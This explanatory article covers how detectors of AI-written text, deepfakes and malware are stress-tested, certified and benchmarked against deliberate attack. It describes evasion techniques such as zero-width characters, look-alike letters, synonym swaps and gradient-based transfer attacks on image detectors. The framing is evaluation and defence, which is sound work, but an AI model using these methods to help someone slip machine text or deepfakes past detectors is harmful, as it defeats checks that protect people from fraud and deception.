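# Testing and Certifying Detectors Against Attack: Can a Benchmark Show That One Is Ready for Use?

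## What is a detector, and what does it have to withstand?

A detector is a program that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text, others whether an image or a recorded voice came out of a generator. Watermark detectors look for a hidden signal that the maker of a generator builds into its output so that people can recognise the output later. Malware detectors score files and apps. At identity checks, detectors try to notice that the face before the camera is a mask, a photograph or a deepfake, which is synthetic footage of a real person. (Object detection, the task of finding cars or pedestrians in a picture, shares only the word.)

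All of these detectors face people who want them to fail. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. People wore masks or showed the camera videos of somebody else to get unemployment money. A detector's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how well it handles such attempts. Researchers therefore attack detectors and count how often the attacks succeed, and a standard collection of such attacks is a benchmark. Alternatively, they prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's decision on a given input. Such a proof is a certificate, which is different from the approval that a testing laboratory issues. Whether a benchmark can show that a detector is ready for use, and what a certificate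 would add, depends on a few definitions.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

For example, a detector might score nine essays on a scale from 0 to 1. Five essays by students score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.70, and four by a language model score 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The operating threshold is the score above which the detector flags an input in actual use. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the five student essays, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%, and three of the four machine essays, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to 0% but also lowers the TPR to 50%.

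Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn machine essay scores higher than a randomly drawn human one. The nine essays make 20 pairs of one machine essay and one human essay. The machine essay scores higher in 18 of them, so AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

No university could accept an FPR of 20%, so careful studies report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, usually 1%. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of half their human documents and measured everything on the other half. Their results also show why AUROC is a poor guide for anyone picking a threshold. When they ran machine-written texts through a paraphrasing program, the AUROC of Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, rose from 0.854 to 0.935,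 but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more uniform, which improved the ranking on average but left fewer texts above the strict cutoff. All nine detectors in the study caught fewer machine-written texts after paraphrasing, even though AUROC rose for five of them.

### Two ways to fool a detector

An attacker's obvious aim is evasion, which means altering an input that the detector should flag so that the detector misses it. A very small edit can be enough. In *Are AI-Generated Text Detectors Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that abbreviating "California" to "Calif." can make a detector built on the language model RoBERTa change its label for a text from machine to human.

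The other aim is to induce a false alarm by altering a genuine input so that the detector flags it. Huang and colleagues tested this too, calling it obfuscation, and consider defence against evasion more important in practice. For malware that is often right, since defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. That priority is much harder to accept when a flag is an accusation against a person. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, into human-written documents. A simple detector based on word probabilities, with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean human texts, flagged 98% of the altered ones.

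Such a false alarm can occur without an attacker, because writers routinely run their own work through grammar checkers and reformat it. But the 98% is an extreme case. The inserted characters broke up almost every three-character sequence in the original, presumably far more disruption than ordinary copying and pasting causes.

### The threat model

A claim that a detector is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies the attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Once the goal is set as evasion or false alarm, the threat model must still specify the attacker's knowledge, access, permitted changes and effort.

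In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters, and can calculate in which direction to change each part of the input to lower the detector's score. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the score or only the verdict. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Attackers who cannot query the detector at all can build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular detector under test.

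Carlini and colleagues hold that a test should assume an attacker with full knowledge. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system must stay secure even when attackers know its design. The defender may keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Effort covers the other resources an attack needs, such as queries, computing time and money, so Huang and colleagues report the average number of queries per text alongside accuracy.

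The attacker in a threat model is hypothetical, as *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) stresses, and may have nothing to do with the attackers a given system actually meets. For example, US prosecutors say that one man got fake driver's licences past ID.me using various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud, and nothing in NIST's account suggests that he knew anything about gradients.

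### What the attacker may change

The permitted changes depend heavily on the medium. For images, the threat model usually sets a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed under a stated distance. One common distance, $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats badly, but defend them, arguing that a model that fails under so narrow an attack will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

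Text has no such natural measure of distance. An attack must preserve the meaning, but the distances a computer can calculate track meaning poorly. Shill and Nandi's zero-width attack leaves the page looking the same to a reader, yet the text's similarity to the original, measured by shared three-character sequences, was 0.000. Their synonym attack replaced about a fifth of the words, which a reader would notice, but left a similarity of 0.689, so by this measure it was a much smaller change. The synonym attack cut the TPR of Binoculars from 0.74 to 0.30.

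A malicious program has to keep working after the attacker has rewritten its bytes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists four constraints on such attacks:

- the transformations that are available to the attacker (adding code, say, but not removing it);
- preserved semantics, meaning that the program still does what it did;
- plausibility to a human who inspects it;
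- robustness to preprocessing, so that a simple clean-up does not undo the attack.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers check the second constraint with a suite of tests. A malware detector usually works on features that it extracts from the file, such as the system functions a program calls. Code that an attacker adds to change one feature tends to change others too, so an attack that looks small as a list of feature values may not correspond to any working program.

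*DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, treats two items on this list, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, as optional. It argues that no machine-learning malware detector yet performs the supposedly trivial clean-up, and that nobody has tested the notion of plausibility empirically. For text, the clean-up does work. When Shill and Nandi stripped out the zero-width characters, 97% of the documents were restored byte for byte, and the false-alarm rate of their word-probability detector fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. The two findings are compatible because clean-up helps only if the detector in use includes it, and a test of the model alone cannot show whether it does.

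Finally, when a detector gets its input from a camera, the attacker can change the scene instead of editing the pixels. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that let their wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else. It is hard to see how a limit on the size of the attacker's changes would apply to a physical disguise such as a wig.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

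Fix a detector $f$ with its threshold, a test set of $n$ inputs, and a threat model. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, let $P(x)$ be everything the attacker may turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the detector classifies correctly under every permitted change:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{x : f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in P(x)\}$$

Computing this number directly is rarely feasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. That gives up to $17^{3072}$ versions of one picture, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods avoid trying every version, but the exact problem is generally intractable for neural networks.

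It is possible to trap $R$ between two numbers, however. Suppose an input is correctly classified and carries a certificate for the whole of $P(x)$. Then no permitted change alters the correct decision, so the input counts towards $R$. The share of such inputs, the certified accuracy, can therefore never exceed $R$. Now suppose an input counts towards $R$. It withstands every permitted change, so it withstands the particular ones that some attack happened to produce. The share that survives the attacks, the accuracy under attack, can therefore never be lower than $R$. Put together:

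$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack lowers the right-hand number towards the true value. A better method of proof raises the left-hand number. Ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs is the right-hand number when there is no attack.

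Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example from a network that reads handwritten digits. One proof method certified 22% of the inputs as robust, and a combination of two methods certified 36% for the same network. The upper bound was 48%, so the network's true robust accuracy was between 36% and 48%. An input may lack a certificate only because the method was too crude to prove it robust.

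The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be tiny or enormous. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier so that proofs about it would be feasible. At a budget of 8/255, it reached 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. A second model, trained only to resist attacks, reached 41.99% under attack but had a certified accuracy of about zero. It may be more robust than the first model, or it may be far less robust in ways the attacks missed.

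Papers use the term *empirical robust accuracy* for two different quantities. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), it means accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Maleki and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound.

The classifiers in these studies sort images into ten classes. Detectors pose a further problem, because a single accuracy figure combines their two kinds of error. Suppose a test set has 900 genuine images and 100 synthetic ones, and a detector never flags anything. No change to an image can alter its decisions, so all of them are certifiable, and it scores 90% certified accuracy despite being useless. The remedy is to apply the inequality to each class separately at the operating threshold. For synthetic inputs, it then bounds the worst-case TPR. For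 genuine inputs, the direction is reversed, so attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case FPR and certificates give an upper bound.

All this holds only if the two measured numbers refer to the same model, the same inputs and the same threat model, and in published comparisons they often don't. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy and robustness under attack for a network intrusion detector, and the second is higher in every row, as one would expect. But the certificate limits the $L_2$ distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), while the attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of the same numerical size, which limits each feature's change separately and can allow a much larger $L_2$ distance. For example, an attacker who shifts each of 100 features by 0.1 stays within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 but moves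 an $L_2$ distance of 1.

The denominators also differ, since the attack figure leaves out inputs that the detector already got wrong. If a detector is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs and an attack flips 200 of those, it has kept 75% of its correct decisions, but its accuracy under attack is 60%. A certified accuracy of 65% would look plausible beside the 75% figure, but it is impossible if accuracy under attack is 60%, so there must be a mistake somewhere. The study rightly presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof.

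It is harder to notice when the other two conditions are not met. The "about zero" figure for Melis and colleagues' second model comes from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds, while the attack figure covers the whole validation set. Even if the verifier could certify one image in ten, it would fail on ten in a row about a third of the time. The model can also differ. Randomized smoothing, a widely used way to obtain certificates, wraps the original classifier in a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. The guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies to the new classifier, so attacks on the original network do not test it. In practice, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

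### What "ready for use" means

A detector is ready when its errors, and the harm they do, are acceptable for a named use, against named attackers, for a limited time. None of the accuracies above shows whether the errors are acceptable, and NIST sets no general level of acceptable risk because the level depends so much on the application. For example, an FPR of 1% means 200 wrongly accused students when a detector checks 20,000 honest essays, but 200 files for an analyst to recheck when it scans 20,000 harmless files.

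The use has to be specified narrowly. Shill and Nandi found that RADAR, a trained text detector, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. That makes it unsuitable for chat messages, however well it does on essays. The attacker has to be specified too. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacked images, reports that detectors of AI-generated images are usually tested against the ordinary post-processing that images undergo without any intent to deceive, and that they remain highly vulnerable to deliberate attack. Such a detector might be good enough for sorting casual reposts but useless against a forger.

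The time limit is the easiest part of a readiness claim to leave out. NIST observes that most defences are in use because they appear to work, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. For eight of the nine text detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, the choice of language model that wrote the text affected performance more than any attack did, so the release of a popular new model can also make a detector unfit for use, even if nobody tries to fool it.

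## How does an attack-based benchmark test a detector?

An attack-based benchmark starts with inputs of known origin, alters them as a hostile person might, and compares the detector's output before and after. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose clean inputs, both genuine ones and ones that the detector should flag, and check that the detector handles them. Attacking a detector that was wrong to begin with shows nothing.
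2. Fix the threat model.
3. Generate the attacked inputs and check that they stay within the permitted changes, for example that an altered text still reads naturally.
4. Fix the detector's threshold on clean genuine inputs.
5. Score the clean and the attacked version of every input.
6. Report the results for each attack and budget separately, next to the false-positive rate.

A detector's threshold can affect the result more than the attack does. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes an attack that swaps letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. At the detector's default threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded 30% of the time, but the detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed those false alarms, and the attack then succeeded 97% of the time. But at that threshold the detector caught only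 1.2% of machine-written texts, so it missed nearly all of them even without the attack. Neither success rate is a useful measure of the attack's strength.

### Fixed sets, attack programs and contests

Many benchmarks are fixed sets of attacked samples, produced once and published for anyone to use. Two unrelated benchmarks of this type are both named RAID, so the image benchmark, *RAID* (2025), is called RAID-Image here, and the text benchmark, *RAID* (2024), is called RAID-Text. A fixed set takes little computing time and can be used without access to a detector's internals. The ensemble attack for RAID-Image took eight hours on one graphics processor, and testing a further detector takes less than an hour. But the samples can't be adapted to the detector being tested.

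A tester can instead run an attack program against each detector, so that the alterations exploit that detector's weaknesses. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* that current image detectors are highly vulnerable to deliberate alterations, and they also fooled a commercial detection tool. Testing this way takes more work, and the result depends on the tester's skill at attacking.

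The third format is a contest in which participants invent the attacks while it runs. In the 2026 deepfake task of ImageCLEF, a group of research contests on images and other media, teams made deepfakes and then tried to detect each other's.

### How RAID-Image produces its attacks

RAID-Image is a transfer test. Its creators built the attacks on seven detectors of AI-generated images, known as surrogates, and published the altered images for testing other detectors. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, they looked for the alteration $\delta$ that makes the seven surrogates as wrong as possible on average:

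$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_m(x+\delta)$ is the score that surrogate $m$ gives the altered image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The loss $L$ grows as the surrogate assigns less probability to the correct answer. Averaging over detectors of different designs steers the search towards weaknesses they share, which a new detector may also have.

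Nobody can try every $\delta$, so the creators used a standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss indicates, for every colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would make the surrogates more wrong. PGD moves each value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats the process from the new image:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

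In this formula, $g_k$ is the gradient in round $k$, averaged over the surrogates, the sign function keeps only its direction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the budget is 8 colour steps and a value has already moved up by 7. Another move of 3 would take it to 10, so the method sets it back to 8, a correction called projection. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method increases the loss here, because the attacker wants it to be high. PGD usually finds a damaging alteration, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

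The benchmark starts with 4,800 real images from a public collection. Four image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF) each made a synthetic counterpart from every image's caption, which brings the total to 24,000. The benchmark includes nine altered versions of every image, real and synthetic, for a total of 216,000 attacked images. These versions come from three attack methods, each applied at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The methods are PGD, a self-tuning variant called APGD, and CWA, which is designed specifically for transfer.

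Three of the seven surrogate detectors, as released, ranked clean images poorly, with AUROCs of 0.45, 0.46 and 0.68. The benchmark's creators retrained these three and one other, which raised the three AUROCs to 0.84, 0.99 and 0.95.

### What the attacks did

RAID-Image skips the threshold step because it had no calibrated thresholds for these images. Instead, it reports AUROC and an "attack success rate", which is the percentage by which the attack lowers AUROC, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as 50%.

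The drop in AUROC under attack can differ completely from the share of synthetic images that evade detection. Suppose a detector scores a genuine image 0.2 and a synthetic one 0.8, and an attack can shift either score by 0.35. Altering both images changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, which reverses the ranking and lowers AUROC from 1 to 0. But a forger would alter only the synthetic image, leaving scores of 0.2 and 0.45. AUROC stays at 1 because the synthetic image still scores higher, but at a threshold of 0.5 it is classified as genuine.

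With full access to the detector under attack, PGD at 16/255 lowered every detector's AUROC to 0.05 or less, and five of the seven fell to zero. The detectors scored almost every attacked genuine image as more synthetic than almost every attacked synthetic one.

Attacks built on a single detector worked mainly on other detectors in the same family. Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and an attack on any one of them cut the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6%. The same attacks lowered the AUROC of two detectors based on convolutional networks, an older design, by no more than 5.5%. An attacker who builds an attack on only one detector therefore has to guess the target's family correctly.

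An ensemble attack mostly removes the need to guess which surrogate to use. In each test, six detectors were attacked together and the resulting images were tested on the seventh. At 16/255, the seventh detector's AUROC fell by 54.7% to 97.6%, to between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise with the same maximum change per value caused average drops of only 9.8% to 15.9% across the three budgets, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. A close relative of the target can still be a better surrogate than the ensemble. One convolutional detector lost 99.3% of its AUROC to an attack built on the other convolutional detector, but 73.5% to the ensemble attack. The ensemble attack also worked on images from 11 further generators, with drops of 39.8% to 97.1%.

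The published images come from attacks on all seven surrogates, so a fair test needs detectors outside that group. The creators tested nine such detectors. They had trained the first four in this table themselves, on the same image collection as the retrained surrogates. The other five came from independent developers.

| Detector | AUROC, clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
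| DINOv2-Reg | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ViT-T | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Every detector got worse, but seven of the nine held up much better than the detectors in the leave-one-out test. The other two collapsed, including DDA, which had the best clean AUROC.

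These figures come from the PGD images, which are not the hardest in the collection. In the leave-one-out test at 8/255, CWA caused an average drop of 85.7%, compared with 70.6% for PGD. A developer who reports results only for the main PGD set is therefore using the easier test, at least at the smaller budgets.

Another test covered two commercial detectors, Sightengine and HIVE, on 50 synthetic images and 50 real ones, this time with a threshold of 0.5. Sightengine flagged 33 of the synthetic images before the attack and none after it. HIVE flagged 30 before and 22 after. Neither flagged any of the real images. Sightengine is clearly vulnerable to this attack, but a difference of eight images is too small to estimate how often HIVE would fail.

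### Does failing RAID-Image prove that a detector is weak?

RAID-Image describes passing its benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. By its account, a detector that fails is not robust, but one that passes may still be fooled by an attack tailored to it or by one built on different surrogates.

Passing an attack-based benchmark does not prove that a detector is robust, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A single successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but only if the claim covers that attack. A bad score therefore does not necessarily mean that a forger can get past the detector.

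One difficulty is that the benchmark has no pass mark. A moderate fall in AUROC can leave every decision at the operating threshold unchanged, but a very low AUROC cannot. At any threshold, each pair of a flagged synthetic image and an unflagged genuine one is correctly ranked, so

$$\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR}) \;\le\; \text{AUROC}.$$

OmniAID's AUROC at 16/255 was 0.15, so a threshold that flagged 1% of the attacked genuine images would catch at most about 15% of the attacked synthetic ones. For DINOv2-Reg, whose AUROC was 0.75, the limit is 76%, which is too high to prove that it failed. Neither AUROC separates missed forgeries from false alarms on attacked genuine images.

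For some detectors, it is also unclear whether the optimisation caused the losses. DINOv2, DINOv2-Reg and ViT-T lost 12.6% to 14.7% of their AUROC at 16/255, which is within the range that the surrogates lost to plain noise. Only the surrogates were tested with plain noise, so these three detectors may simply handle noisy images badly, which would be a real weakness even without an attacker.

Larger budgets distort the pictures more. The altered pictures' average SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The creators decline to call any of the alterations imperceptible, but they recommend reporting results at the two larger budgets. A forger who needs a picture to pass as an ordinary photograph might not accept that much distortion.

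Finally, the creators saved the images as PNGs, which preserve every pixel value, whereas pictures online usually go through lossy compression. In a side experiment at 16/255, they applied JPEG compression at quality 75 to the images from the leave-one-out test. For the three CLIP-based detectors, the drop in AUROC shrank from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. For one of them at 8/255, it shrank from 75.3% to 21.4%. Part of the remaining drop may come from the compression itself, because the creators compared the results with clean, uncompressed images.

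Their answer, which follows Carlini and colleagues' defence of narrow budgets, is that a realistic attack would be stronger because the attacker could tailor it to the target and make it survive compression. This is plausible, and Mavali and colleagues' attack on a commercial tool supports it, but it is an inference the benchmark does not test. It is strongest for a detector whose performance collapses at 8/255 and does not recover after compression. It is much weaker for one whose performance drops moderately at 32/255 on uncompressed images.

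### RAID-Text and what happened to it

RAID-Text, by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, shows how a fixed test set goes out of date. It starts with 14,971 human-written documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poetry and reviews. Eleven language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, generated counterparts using up to four settings for choosing the next word. The human and generated documents total 523,985. Each appears in one clean and 11 altered versions, which makes 6,287,820 texts in all.

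The threat model is an attacker who has one try and no knowledge of the detector, so the alterations are generic. Some change characters, by inserting invisible ones, adding spaces, switching the case of letters or using look-alike letters. Others change words or numbers, by misspelling words, using British spellings, substituting synonyms, dropping articles or shuffling digits. Of the remaining two, one paraphrases the text and the other adds paragraph breaks.

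The creators tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, and set each threshold to flag 5% of human texts. One of the 12, ZeroGPT, could not get its false-positive rate below 16.9%. No single alteration worked on everything:

| Share of machine texts caught at 5% FPR | Clean | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
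| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| RoBERTa (large, trained on GPT-2) | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 21.3% |

Some of the attacks helped the detectors. The creators think this is probably because the programs supplying the paraphrases and synonyms date from the same period as the RoBERTa detector and were trained on similar data, so their output looked more like the machine text that the detector was trained to flag.

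Changing the generator's settings, which people can do without trying to evade detection, reduced detection more than most attacks did. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote when it always chose the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random word choice and a repetition penalty.

The creators expected the benchmark to become less useful over time. New language models would make its texts obsolete, and developers would specialise in the weaknesses it covers, even without training on its examples. They therefore withheld the labels for 10% of the data and separately ranked detectors that had trained on the benchmark. Within a year, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that several teams in a follow-up contest had caught more than 99% of the machine texts at a 5% FPR, compared with 85.0% for the best detector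 on clean texts in 2024. But every language model and kind of writing in the contest's test data had also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore showed that a detector can handle many known sources at once, but it did not test detectors on new ones.

The collection has since grown. *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025), which describes an entry to that contest, reports more than 10 million documents, 12 attacks, and additional languages such as Czech and German. The number of language models was still 11.

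*DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026), which presents a new text detector, described the benchmark as reflecting the field in 2024. The new detector's clean-up step neutralises most alterations to the surface of a text before the detector reads it, but changes of wording remain difficult. Shill and Nandi found much the same when they reran the 11 attacks on nine detectors. Clean-up undid two of the three most damaging attacks, but not word substitution. Originality's 9.3% may therefore no longer hold if the company has since added a similar step.

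### ImageCLEF 2026: forgers against unseen detectors

A contest can bring in new attacks each time it runs. In the spring of 2026, teams in the ImageCLEF deepfake task had a month to make images of more than 300 people, using one short video of each. The images had to resemble the person and match prescribed positions of facial features. The detection round opened after that deadline, and teams had another month to sort deepfakes from genuine images without any training data from the organisers. The test images included deepfakes made by the organisers and by the other teams.

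The organisers scored each set of forgeries against their own detectors and the participants' detectors. The forgers had submitted their images before the detection round began, so they could not adjust them to the participants' detectors. All 11 image entries evaded the organisers' detectors more often than the participants'. One entry's evasion score against the participants' detectors was exactly zero, which is hard to believe because one of those detectors flagged only 6% of the participants' deepfakes. Without that entry, the average evasion rate was 65% against the organisers' detectors and 42% against the participants'.

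Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe the entry with the highest evasion rates in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They optimised their images against 12 detectors and tested transfer on five other groups of detectors, which the images evaded 89% to 100% of the time. In the contest, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time but the participants' detectors only 57.6% of the time. The attackers' transfer test on detectors they had chosen was therefore a poor guide to how the images would do against detectors that other people picked.

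Kim and colleagues suggest that the organisers' detectors probably belonged to the same families as their 12 targets. This fits the single-surrogate results from RAID-Image, but the contest cannot confirm it, because many of the participants' detectors were hard to evade as a result of flagging too many images, including genuine ones. Of the 22 image detectors, eight flagged more than half of the genuine images in the organisers' main set, and two flagged about 90%. The contest did not hold the detectors to a common false-positive rate, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 90% and 57.6% reflects real resistance.

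The detector with the best overall score still flagged 40% of those genuine images. Kim and colleagues came second in detection, catching 99.4% of the organisers' deepfakes but flagging 57% of the same genuine images. They traced much of the problem to their decision rule. Using a calibration set of 5,000 synthetic and 2,000 genuine images, they had added a condition that caught 825 more forgeries and produced 392 more false alarms. This looked like a net gain of 433, but the condition raised the FPR by 19.6 percentage points and the TPR by only 16.5. Their detector also compared every test image with a list of their own 1,002 forgeries, which is of no use outside the contest.

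Their forgeries do make it harder to dismiss a failure on RAID-Image as the result of large budgets and uncompressed files. The alterations stayed within 2/255, a quarter of that benchmark's smallest budget, and the team designed them to survive JPEG compression. Another contest, IPLAB's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026*, includes compression and the kind of processing that social media platforms apply. Its 2025 edition found deepfake detectors vulnerable under controlled conditions, without these additions.

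## What does it prove if the attacks fail?

When an attack fails, either the detector is hard to fool or the attacker searched badly, and the score looks the same in both cases. On RAID-Image, the detector DINOv2-Reg held up far better than OmniAID. It may be harder to fool, or the ready-made attacks may have been better suited to OmniAID. Somebody would have to attack DINOv2-Reg directly to find out, and if that attack also failed, it could still be because the attacker searched badly.

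### How a weak detector survives an attack

The most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness is gradient masking, where the defence hides or distorts its gradients, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of automated attacks on published defences. Suppose a detector rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it scores the image. A tiny change to a value almost always disappears in the rounding, so the score stays the same and the gradient that PGD follows is zero. PGD then takes no step and returns the original image.

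A detector that rounds its input values to the nearest multiple of 16 can pass the test without being any harder to fool. Rounding can even enlarge a small change: 119 rounds to 112 and 121 rounds to 128, so a difference of 2 in the input becomes a difference of 16 in what the scoring network receives. An attacker who calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding can still learn which way to change the values.

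Poor settings can have the same effect. If the budget is 8 colour steps but PGD makes only five rounds of one step each, no colour value moves by more than 5 steps. An attack can also get stuck near its starting point even when a second run from a different random start would have succeeded.

A competent attack can also fail because it is aimed at the wrong target. This mistake is harder to notice, and it has been common throughout the field's history. For example, a tester may attack the scoring network and ignore the filter in front of it, or use images that fooled last year's version of the detector.

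### From ten broken detectors to a standard test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied detectors meant to catch images that someone had altered to fool a classifier. Seven papers had proposed ten such methods in about a year. Carlini and Wagner attacked each one with three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker did not know there was a detector. At the middle level, the attacker knew the detector's design and trained a substitute to practise on. At the highest level, the attacker had all the detector's parameters.

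Six of the ten methods did much worse than their inventors believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. The fully informed attacker beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten was a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits that Carlini and Wagner had made by attacking the original ten-class version. They then ran the same attack on the eleven-class version, and it succeeded every time. The average alteration, measured as $L_2$ distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The 98.5% figure was correct, but it measured only how well the detector recognises attacks on a different model.

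Full knowledge is not enough if the attacker turns it into a bad search. The attack in this study looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$$

where the first term is the size of the alteration, $\ell$ is low when the attack succeeds, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If $\ell$ varies by several orders of magnitude from one image to the next, no value of $c$ works well. The search either ignores the size of the change or ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of $\ell$ often made a defence look much more robust than it was.

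Their solution for a detector that ran as a separate network beside the digit classifier shows what fitting an attack involves. They treated the two networks as a single classifier with an extra class for "altered", and gave that class the score

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_F(x)_j$ is the classifier's raw score for digit $j$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. The extra class scores higher than every digit when $Z_D(x)$ is positive, and lower than the leading digit when it is negative. The attacker therefore only has to give a wrong digit the highest score overall, and the combined score changes smoothly enough for the search to work. This attack also succeeded every time, with an average alteration of 2.31.

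In 2020 two papers drew different lessons from such failures. In one, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which prevents testers from choosing bad settings. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fixed sequence of four attacks with no parameters to set. Three follow gradients, while the fourth, Square, needs only the model's scores, so it can get past some masked gradients. AutoAttack became the standard test for robust image classifiers, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them.

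In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argued instead that each defence needs its own attack. They broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench*.

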